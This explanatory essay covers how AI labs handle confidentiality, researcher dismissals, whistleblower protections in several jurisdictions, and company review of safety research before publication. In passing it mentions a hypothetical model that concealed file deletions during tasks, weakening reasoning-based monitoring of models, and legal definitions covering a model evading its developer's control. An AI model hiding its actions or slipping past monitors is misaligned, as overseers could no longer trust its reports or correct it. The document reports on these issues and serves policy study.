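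Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security on the way to human-level AI. He had taken out what he thought was sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. When he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for such AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was already public, since OpenAI had announced in 2023 that it aimed to solve the control problem for superhuman AI within four years. He also said he had earlier annoyed the company's leaders by sending board members a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

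Aschenbrenner's case resembles Balesni's. Both men say they removed the sensitive parts before sharing anything, so each relied on his own judgement of what was sensitive, and OpenAI's definition left the company free to disagree. But Aschenbrenner says he was told which specific passage was at issue, which Korbak says never happened to him. This makes Aschenbrenner's complaint much easier to assess, because a reader can compare a planning date with a public announcement and conclude that sharing the date probably did little harm. The comparison does not show whether the company also had other reasons for dismissing him, and the account is still only his.

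### Telling enforcement from retaliation

OpenAI's statements provide almost no evidence of whether it dismissed the researchers for leaking or because it wanted to be rid of critics. In either case, a company would say that the person broke its rules, that the details are confidential and that it welcomes safety concerns. The researchers' denials provide almost no evidence either, because an employee would deny leaking whether or not they had done it.

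Confidential evidence makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a dismissal was justified, but it can be hard even without confidentiality. Early in 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow AI erotica in ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". OpenAI named the offence in this case, but outsiders still could not judge who was right.

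American courts have long faced the same difficulty in discrimination cases. Under the Supreme Court's decision in McDonnell Douglas v. Green (1973), the employee first shows grounds for suspicion, the employer then offers a lawful reason, and the employee may try to prove that the reason is a pretext. Judges look at the timing, whether the employer's story has changed, and how the employer treated others who did the same thing.

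The timing of the October dismissals does little to show whether they were retaliation. All three researchers had posted on X in September about safety or slowing down, which fits retaliation, but the Astra article also appeared that month, and any company would look for a leak straight afterwards. OpenAI's explanations are not much better as evidence. It gave each researcher a different reason, which might mean that it was looking for excuses or that the three had done different things.

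How OpenAI treated other employees would be much better evidence. If other staff signed the July letter, criticised the company in public and kept their jobs, then speaking out was probably not the only cause of the dismissals. If dozens of researchers exchanged disappearing messages with outside colleagues and OpenAI dismissed only these three, its stated reason looks weak. Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI for part of this evidence: whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Citing The New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The later careers of those two employees would also be relevant.

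A broad duty makes even this kind of evidence harder to interpret. Suppose a company has 200 safety staff and defines confidential information so broadly that 120 of them break the rule at least once a year. If the company then decides to investigate a critic, it has a 60% chance of finding a genuine breach, even if the breach had little to do with the decision to investigate. Dismissing the critic would be both enforcement of a real rule and retaliation. Proving the breach would not clear the company, because it would not explain why the company looked at the critic's phone and not those of the other 199 staff.

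### Vague rules, strict rules and spies

In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) accused OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for evaluators less than three weeks before the dismissals. The three writers help AI whistleblowers and are not neutral, and they overstate the contradiction. A company can consistently open its records to an evaluator through one channel and forbid staff to use others, but it has to tell staff which channel is allowed.

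A vague rule can silence people more than a strict one, even if it is enforced leniently. For example, an evaluator might want to discuss ten subjects with a researcher. If a written rule clearly bans five of them, the researcher can discuss the other five. Under a vague rule, her managers might object to only two, but she can't tell which two. She therefore discusses only the three that she has heard senior colleagues discuss openly, and the evaluator learns less. The Supreme Court made a similar point about vague laws in Grayned v. City of Rockford (1972), saying that people stay much further from a boundary when they can't see where it is. The constitutional rule binds governments and not private employers, but a researcher who needs her salary has the same reason to be cautious.

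Vagueness can work well while people trust each other. The three wrote that until their dismissal, the ways of speaking and working that now frightened their colleagues had been an integral part of working at OpenAI. A lawyer drafting a precise rule might have allowed much less. But that freedom depended on everyone's belief that management would be reasonable, and an unexplained dismissal can destroy the belief overnight. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they "could be next, without being told why". (That is her prediction of how colleagues would react, and nobody has published a survey of them.)

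The argument favours strict rules only if they leave safety staff something useful to say, because a rule can be clear and still forbid them to tell outsiders anything.

Companies reply that they cannot put every rule in writing and that they face spies. Weeks before the Signal story, police arrested an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal. A spy could learn what a company values most from a detailed list of forbidden subjects, and nobody can list the secrets of a design that does not exist yet. A security team may also have to cut off someone's access before it can prove a suspicion. Explaining a dismissal in public might confirm that a leaked detail was correct.

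These are good reasons for discretion about whom to watch, how to watch them and what to announce, but they don't explain why OpenAI shouldn't tell Korbak what he did. He already knows what he told METR, so OpenAI could write to him privately to say which message broke which rule without giving away a secret. Balesni publicly invited the company to send its specific concerns to the three directly. OpenAI may also be saying little because its lawyers worry about a lawsuit, or because a precise accusation could expose a colleague who reported the conversation or reveal how the security team works. The last two concerns might justify leaving something out of the letter, but they are poor reasons for not sending one.

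The espionage argument is also weaker for people whom the company itself put in contact with outsiders. Before the next such investigation, OpenAI could give its technical contact a page of written instructions listing which records to discuss, which subjects to avoid, which messaging channel to use and whom to call when it's unclear whether a question is allowed. This would slow some conversations, perhaps by a day when nobody answers the call. The contact could also show the instructions to the security team if it ever asked to see his phone.

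## Legal protection for people who warn despite an agreement

The law can protect people who give a warning that an agreement forbids, and some laws also void the contract terms that restrict such warnings. Protection depends on what the employee reports, to whom, and whether the law covers people in that job. An employee usually has to meet all three conditions to be protected.

American law protects AI researchers poorly mainly on the first, because most of it covers only reports of lawbreaking. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published in June 2024, criticized this gap. Eleven of its 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. All four signatories then working at OpenAI signed anonymously. The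 prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. Staff would have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Staff could also raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
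4. A company would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding because it would excuse a real breach of confidentiality. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed, traced the principles to Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal and the company's NDAs, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). But the principles were requests to companies, so a researcher who wants to warn someone today has to rely on the law.

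### A lawful release that looks dangerous

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks if a user gets around its safeguards. The company's evaluators expect such attacks to cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its competitors, the company releases the model with added safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade.

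Suppose the company in the original example describes its test results accurately instead of misrepresenting them, so that nothing it does is clearly illegal in the United States. A safety researcher in its San Francisco office wants to tell (a) a regulator or (b) a journalist what the company is doing.

### American rules now in force

The federal immunity for trade secrets, which Congress added in 2016, does not help her, because she doesn't suspect a violation of law. Even if she did, the immunity removes only liability under trade secret law, according to the US Government Publishing Office's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, so it would not stop the company from dismissing her.

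The immunity is more useful to someone who does suspect lawbreaking. That person may include the secret in a court document filed under seal and, if they sue the employer for retaliation, give it to their lawyer. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity. Under the text published by the US Government Publishing Office, employers must mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, or refer there to a policy on reporting suspected violations. An employer that does neither cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee. This penalty is mild because it costs nothing unless the employer sues.

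Securities law is stricter about the agreements themselves. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the Commission's staff about a possible securities violation. The ban covers even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, according to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. In 2015 the SEC acted against the engineering company KBR over the wording of its agreement alone. The SEC did not allege that KBR had deterred anyone from reporting, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022). KBR settled and rewrote the agreement.

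Anonymous whistleblowers invoked the same rule against OpenAI in 2024, in a complaint to the SEC and a letter dated 1 July. Their lawyers listed four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). They said that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements secret, and give up the money that Congress intended for whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold put the SEC's whistleblower awards since 2012 at more than $2.2 billion.

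The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing an NDA, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and present staff about their rights. Senator Chuck Grassley then asked Sam Altman for the revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities since the start of 2023, and whether OpenAI had granted it (Grassley, 2024). The SEC would not confirm to Business Insider that a complaint existed, and no public penalty against OpenAI appears to have followed.

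The complaint could succeed without helping the researcher in the example, because the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) notes that these rules apply to private companies as well as listed ones. It also relays advice from Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, that the safest way to report an AI safety concern is an anonymous complaint to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. That advice is sensible if a company has misled its investors about safety, but a researcher worried about a power grid would have to present her warning as a complaint about how the company treated its shareholders.

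California comes closest to covering her. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects every employee but only for reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 added protection for reporting certain dangers that break no law, and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definitions. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

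- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Her report doesn't qualify for protection because the expected damage is too small. Even if it were $5 billion, the report wouldn't qualify, because people would be directing the attacks. She would have a better claim if the model attacked the grid by itself. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, finds other odd results. A risk of 49 deaths is too small to count, and a risk of several hundred deaths may not count if they would happen in separate incidents.

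The law also protects only "covered employees" who report these dangers, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls this definition quite narrow, while LawAI thinks it probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, and a court may have to decide. The law excludes contractors, although early drafts included them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

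Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents these reports. The list does not include journalists, so a contract may still forbid the employee to speak to the press.

If a covered employee shows that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway. OpenAI has had to show the public much less about its dismissals in October 2026. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider how the retaliation might frighten other staff. Damages would worry the company more than the state's fine, which is at most $10,000 per violation,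 or 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large" under SB 53.

SB 53 helps more people indirectly, by making some previously legal conduct illegal. If a large developer makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks or does not follow its own published safety framework, any of its employees can now report the violation under the general law. The researcher in the example lacks this protection because her company was honest.

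A researcher might be better protected in New York or Illinois, where the law doesn't require a billion dollars in damage. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* reports that New York protects reports of serious danger to even one person, and that Illinois protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

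### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of listed EU laws, and the AI Act extended it to breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. The gap in American law may be narrower in Europe, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Releasing a model with safeguards that staff know to be weak may therefore be a breach in Europe but lawful in California. The directive also treats conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it.

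A researcher in the company's Paris office could therefore report to a national authority or to the European Commission's AI Office, which has its own channel for AI whistleblowers. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it shows a breach. The directive also covers former staff, job applicants, contractors and suppliers' workers, and nobody can sign away its protection.

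It also protects some disclosures to the press. She could go to a journalist if she had reported to the authority and it had not taken appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months. She could go immediately if she had reasonable grounds to think the danger to the public was imminent or manifest, or that the authority was likely to do nothing or to expose her to retaliation. Three months is a long time after a model's release, so much would depend on whether a court agreed that the danger was imminent.

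British law can protect a warning even if no one has broken the law. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker may disclose information that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show a likely danger to anyone's health or safety. A warning about an attack that would shut down hospitals would qualify, but a warning about one that would only empty bank accounts would need a different ground, such as a crime. The act voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure.

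A researcher bound by the lifelong ban on criticism in Google DeepMind's older British contracts can still make a protected disclosure. The ban may cover ordinary criticism, though, because a protected disclosure has to convey information, and an opinion about the company's ethics usually doesn't.

A British researcher who wants to warn a regulator must choose the right one from an official list that sets out which subjects each body covers, and Britain has no general AI regulator. To be protected when she tells a journalist, she must reasonably believe the information is substantially true and not act for personal gain. Normally she must also have reported the matter already, or fear that reporting it would lead to retaliation or a cover-up. Going to the press must also be reasonable in the circumstances. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious matters.

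### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap in American law. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists it as referred to the Senate's health, education and labor committee. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In early December, Whistleblower Network News was still asking readers to petition Congress to pass the act.

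The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would protect employees, former employees and independent contractors who report an AI company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of breaches of federal law and, under the bill's definitions, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology. No contract could waive these rights. The House text on Congress.wiki allows reports to any member of Congress, which SB 53 leaves unclear, but again not to journalists.

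In July 2026, two groups that support the bill published a list of its weaknesses. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object most strongly to the bill's wording on failing to respond appropriately, because a whistleblower would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, and the company could point to any response, even a cosmetic one. In the example, the company would point to its safeguards.

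The objection is sound but somewhat overstated. The House text also protects a report of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is a violation, so the researcher would need good reasons to think the safeguards were inadequate, but not proof. Her colleagues' test results might provide those reasons. Deleting the phrase would still help her, because she would not have to argue about a term that has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law.

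Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover outside evaluators, who are not employed by the developer they may need to report. They would add violations of state AI laws, since states have legislated faster than Congress. They also propose that the bill's double back pay explicitly include equity, which by self-reported figures makes up 44% to 57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic. Finally, they want the bill to address visas, which it does not mention, because an employer could still retaliate by withdrawing its sponsorship of a foreign researcher.

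The answers for the hypothetical release are as follows:

| Rule | (a) Telling a regulator | (b) Telling a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| US trade secret immunity | No; she suspects no violation | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Only the SEC, and only about a possible securities violation | No |
| California, general law and SB 53 | No; no violation, and the danger is not "catastrophic" | No |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Yes, if she reasonably believes the release breaches the act | Only after officials fail to act, or in urgent or hopeless cases |
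| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes, if someone's health or safety is at risk and she picks the right regulator | Sometimes, under stricter conditions |
| Proposed federal act | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company's response was inadequate | No |

### Whether a court would enforce the agreement

Where no whistleblower law applies, the company could still lose a lawsuit over the contract. A new promise is generally binding only if the person making it gets something new in return. OpenAI's departing staff already owned their vested equity, so they had a good argument that the company gave them nothing new for their silence. The company could have answered that they had agreed to sign a release when they took the job. Anthropic paid severance in return for its clauses, which makes them easier to defend in court. The mutual clauses that OpenAI left in place in 2024 may be the easiest to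 enforce, because a mutual clause also gives the employee something in return.

American courts sometimes refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower. But LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether this judge-made protection will apply. A researcher would therefore have to break the agreement before finding out whether they were protected.

Legislators can deal with this by making a clause either unenforceable or illegal. If it is merely unenforceable, a company can keep it in every contract without penalty, and it may still worry people who don't know the law. If it is illegal, the company can be penalized before anyone breaks the agreement, as KBR was. The federal bill would make such clauses unenforceable, but Gitau and colleagues want it to make them illegal by copying the SEC's rule. That seems more useful because it would help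 employees who never consult a lawyer.

### Reporting inside the company

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal way to report catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act's transparency rules. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform its officers and directors every quarter, except any who are accused of wrongdoing.

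The anonymity may be weak. If only six people saw a test's results, a report that mentions those results has six possible authors, and LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly bar a company from trying to find out which of them wrote it. LawAI also found that an employee may use the channel in good faith, but the section protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. Someone who reports an honest hunch and loses her anonymity may therefore have no claim under the section.

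Companies can promise more than the law requires, as OpenAI does in its published Raising Concerns Policy. Anthropic had not published a policy when it answered the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025). Under the option for companies with a non-public policy, it wrote that it expected to share more soon. Google has told reporters that it has internal channels for safety concerns, which is different from publishing the rules that govern them.

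Employees can read an internal policy at work, but publishing it also lets outsiders check whether it covers dangers that break no law and whether it protects contractors. The Future of Life Institute asked about both. Outsiders can also notice if the company later removes a promise, and former employees can read the policy without asking the company for a copy.

### Officials only, or the public too

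Nearly all the American rules protect warnings to officials but not to the press or the public, and there is a serious case for that limit. LawAI argues that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a competitor's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. A government office with secure systems can receive the full technical details, which a journalist shouldn't have.

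Another reason is that employees can be mistaken. If 200 safety employees each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that a release is an imminent danger, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 87%. An official can check that person's report against the evidence and quietly drop it, whereas a newspaper story might damage the company before anyone has checked the claim.

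Officials may be unable to do anything about a lawful danger. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An official could believe the researcher's report and still have no power to delay the release. If the public knew, customers could at least protect their systems and legislators could change the law.

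Keeping secrets safe doesn't require banning every public warning. A law could protect a researcher who told a journalist that the company's own evaluators expect the safeguards to fail, but not one who published the prompts that defeat them.

Gitau and colleagues propose a compromise closer to the European rule. Their proposal would protect public disclosure if earlier reports had brought no adequate action within a reasonable period, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believed that official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. It would not cover classified information.

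The futility condition needs tightening. When a release is lawful, no official has the power to stop it, so an employee can nearly always say that reporting it is futile. She could then skip the officials in the cases where they most need to hear of the danger. A better rule would require her to report to a named office first and wait a short fixed time, perhaps two weeks, unless the harm was likely to come sooner. It would also protect her for disclosing only what the public needs to understand the danger. If Congress gave that office the power to delay a release while it investigated, the case for keeping reports confidential would be much stronger.

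## Company review of research before publication

Few researchers become whistleblowers. Many more ask their employer for permission to publish a result, so pre-publication review probably affects the release of more safety findings than any whistleblower law does. Outsiders know little about these reviews because a paper that a company blocks usually leaves no public trace.

### How a draft goes through review

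Researchers normally first send a draft to their manager, often shortly before a conference deadline. If the draft described the hypothetical model that concealed 12 file deletions in 200 tasks, the manager would check the experiment and statistics. A lawyer would look for trade secrets and patentable ideas, and someone from security would look for details that could help an attacker. Communications staff might then ask whether the paper has to name the model, whether "concealed" is too strong, and whether the authors could add a paragraph about the repair.

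Company reviewers can approve a draft, ask for softer wording, delay it until after a product launch, or reject it. Their decisions also affect which papers researchers choose to write. If a sensitive paper takes five months to clear, the next researcher with a similar idea may pick another topic, particularly if she needs publications to get her next job. If she thinks a sensitive paper has a 50% chance of approval and an uncontroversial one is certain to pass, publishing the sensitive paper has to be worth twice as much to her for her to choose it.

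Google's 2020 review procedure is unusually well documented because reporters obtained internal web pages and correspondence about it. According to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), the company already checked papers for trade secrets and similar problems. That year it added a "sensitive topics" review, which asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects. The dozens of subjects listed included China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Google said on an internal page that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". It declined to comment to Reuters.

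Review can be slow. One Google employee called the process for a 2020 paper a "long-haul", and the authors and reviewers had exchanged more than 100 emails about it.

### Three purposes, one answer

A company may use the same procedure to protect trade secrets, to contain information hazards and to protect its reputation. In the concealment example, these purposes justify very different cuts:

| Purpose | What a reviewer would cut | When the reason runs out |
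|---|---|---|
| Protecting trade secrets | The guess about the training step | When competitors know the method or no longer need it |
| Containing information hazards | The prompts and the monitoring trick | Soon after the company fixes the flaw |
| Protecting reputation | The number 12, the word "concealed" or the model's name | Possibly never |

The authors may receive only one answer, such as "not yet". A reviewer who dislikes the concealment rate can cite security, and the authors may not know whether that was the real reason. Requiring reviewers to put each requested change under one of the three headings would help, because a colleague could then ask how deleting the number 12 keeps a secret from a competitor.

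Comparing a surviving draft with the published version can show why a paper was changed. Reviewers protecting a trade secret usually remove a method and keep the result. If the method stays but the conclusion becomes more positive, the reviewers were probably concerned about the company's reputation.

### Google's disputes in 2020

Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One case involved a paper on aligning recommender systems with human values; YouTube uses such a system to choose what a user sees next. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google's products. In the draft, they had expressed concern about disinformation, discriminatory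 results and political polarisation, but in the published version they wrote instead that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The paper also came out without crediting Google's researchers, for reasons Reuters could not establish.

In another paper, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after reviewers asked them to, a source told Reuters. They wrote that they had used Google Translate and mentioned in a separate sentence that they had corrected inaccurate translations. An attentive reader could infer that Google Translate had made the mistakes, but someone looking for evidence of the product's errors would probably miss the connection.

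The paper that took 100 emails showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a *Harry Potter* novel. The draft explained how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After the review, the authors removed the discussion of legal risks and kept the finding. The most likely motive was to avoid giving an admission to people who might sue, as the removed text was neither a trade secret nor an information hazard. A reader who knew only the technical result would not have learned that people inside Google saw a legal problem, though Google's lawyers could fairly have said that computer scientists are not the right people to decide what breaks European law.

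The best-known dispute of that year involved Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell and left in December. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper arguing that AI that mimics human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, complained that the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review.

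Dean's complaint that the paper ignored relevant work would be ordinary in academic peer review. A journal's referee would ask the authors to discuss that work. Authors who disagreed could try another journal, but an employee cannot take a paper to another employer's reviewers. Mitchell told Reuters that a company has "a serious problem of censorship" when it blocks suitable research on grounds that good peer review would not accept.

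Gebru's paper did appear at a conference in March 2021. Google could not order her co-authors at the University of Washington to withdraw it. A safety paper written entirely by company staff doesn't have that protection.

Dean also pointed out that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, and he said the company was improving its review. The three troubled papers Reuters found are few by comparison, but it relied on leaked correspondence and sources willing to talk, so there may have been others. The 200 also include only papers that passed review.

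### Google DeepMind's rules of 2025

By 2025 Google had a stronger commercial reason to keep its research private. Its researchers had published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. According to the report, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now.

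That is a good trade secret argument. Some people who worry about AI might also welcome the embargo, since it slows the spread of methods for building more powerful models. But the chief executive of the AI startup Iris.ai complained that the rules would stifle innovation, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

*DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (Ars Technica, 2025) reports that, according to three former researchers, DeepMind was also especially reluctant to share papers that made Gemini, Google's own model, look bad compared with others. This motive has less to do with methods. A competitor could use such a paper in its sales pitch but would learn nothing from it about how to build a model. Customers choosing between the two models would learn much more.

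Six months is also a long time to delay a safety finding, though much depends on which papers Google counts as strategic. OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its 2024 launch, sources told Fortune (2024). If a company tests a model in nine days and holds the resulting paper for six months, customers will use the model for most of those six months before they can read about its flaws. The company can avoid this by publishing the main result in the system card and delaying only the paper.

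### Departures from OpenAI

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who advised OpenAI's leaders on preparing for human-level AI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's rules, but he had not always agreed with its decisions, and the constraints had "become too much" for him. OpenAI did not respond when Business Insider asked for comment.

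His account is believable partly because it is mild. He did not accuse OpenAI of suppressing a particular paper, and he still recommended working there to most people. He also mentioned a shortage of time, so he might have published less than he wanted under any rules. But if someone who helped write the rules found them too burdensome, junior researchers with less influence over the reviewers probably find them even more so.

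Brundage gave another reason that better review would not address. He thought people were right to question policy ideas from a company with money at stake, and he noted that they often dismissed industry warnings about rapid progress as hype. So review can make readers trust a company's paper less even when the company approves it unchanged, because they cannot know that nobody changed it.

Researchers who work outside a company's review procedure can still face pressure. Fortune reported that Helen Toner, an academic researcher who sat on OpenAI's board, angered Sam Altman with a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

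In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four sources, that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing findings such as how many jobs AI might replace, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left because of this. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who went to METR. He wrote in his farewell message that the team had to choose between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

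OpenAI's side comes mainly from an internal message by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Landymore reports in *Closed Book* that Kwon addressed the company's handling of "hard subjects" and argued that it should build solutions as well as raise problems. A company that releases a technology has more responsibility for the results than a university that only studies it. That is a good reason to work on solutions, but a poor reason to withhold a measurement until a solution exists, because governments and workers might find their own solutions if they saw the numbers.

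The reporting lines partly support Cunningham's complaint. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that the team's head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, reports to Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs and made his name in political damage control. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That finding may well be correct, but a department whose job is to persuade governments has an obvious interest in which of the team's results come out first.

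Google has since made a similar change closer to AI safety. It moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics fear the team will lose access and independence. Nobody has tied the move to a blocked paper, so for now it shows only who will have authority over the team's work.

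### Alignment research in 2026

Most of the documented disputes involve research on economics and AI ethics. The closest alignment case of 2026 is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, mainly over their contact with outsiders rather than a paper that reviewers had refused. The case is still relevant to publication because researchers usually discuss unfinished work with outside experts long before they submit a draft. If staff stop having those conversations, their papers will be worse, even if company reviewers approve every one.

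The joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, also shows how much a researcher's freedom to publish depends on where they work. Before joining OpenAI, the three helped start a position paper by people from across the industry, which argued that a model's readable reasoning gave safety researchers a valuable but fragile way to monitor it. At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why this monitoring had become less effective in the company's Astra-class models. He could help publish the general warning as an outsider, but once he worked at OpenAI, he needed the company's permission to publish what he learned about the problem.

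OpenAI has a written policy for some findings of this kind. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, two weeks before the dismissals, sets out which examples of misbehaviour the company will report, how it decides on disclosure and what each report will contain. OpenAI released six reports with the framework, covering unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. This is better than deciding each case from scratch, because a researcher can point to the policy when a manager hesitates, but the framework is voluntary and OpenAI applies it to itself.

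### A nonprofit that chose secrecy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment since the early 2000s, decided to stop publishing most of its research even though it had no product to protect. Its director, Nate Soares, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default" in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018). Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication would bring a specific safety benefit.

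The main reason was an unusual kind of information hazard. MIRI was looking for basic theory that would make advanced AI easier to aim at a chosen goal, and Soares could not predict whether the same theory would also make AI more powerful. He thought it might resemble interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. This makes the error visible but doesn't speed anything up, so an alignment theory like it would be safe to publish widely. Or it might resemble probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. MIRI might need years to find out which kind of theory it had, so it preferred to wait.

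Soares also thought secrecy would help the researchers think. Some of them, including him, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet checked. At closed MIRI retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group, people reported thinking more freely. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time, and he doubted that they gained much from it.

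He said MIRI expected to find it harder to recruit, raise money, get criticism from visiting scientists and help researchers elsewhere, and he called these drawbacks substantial. He also acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited, the more likely it was that someone else would waste time finding the same result.

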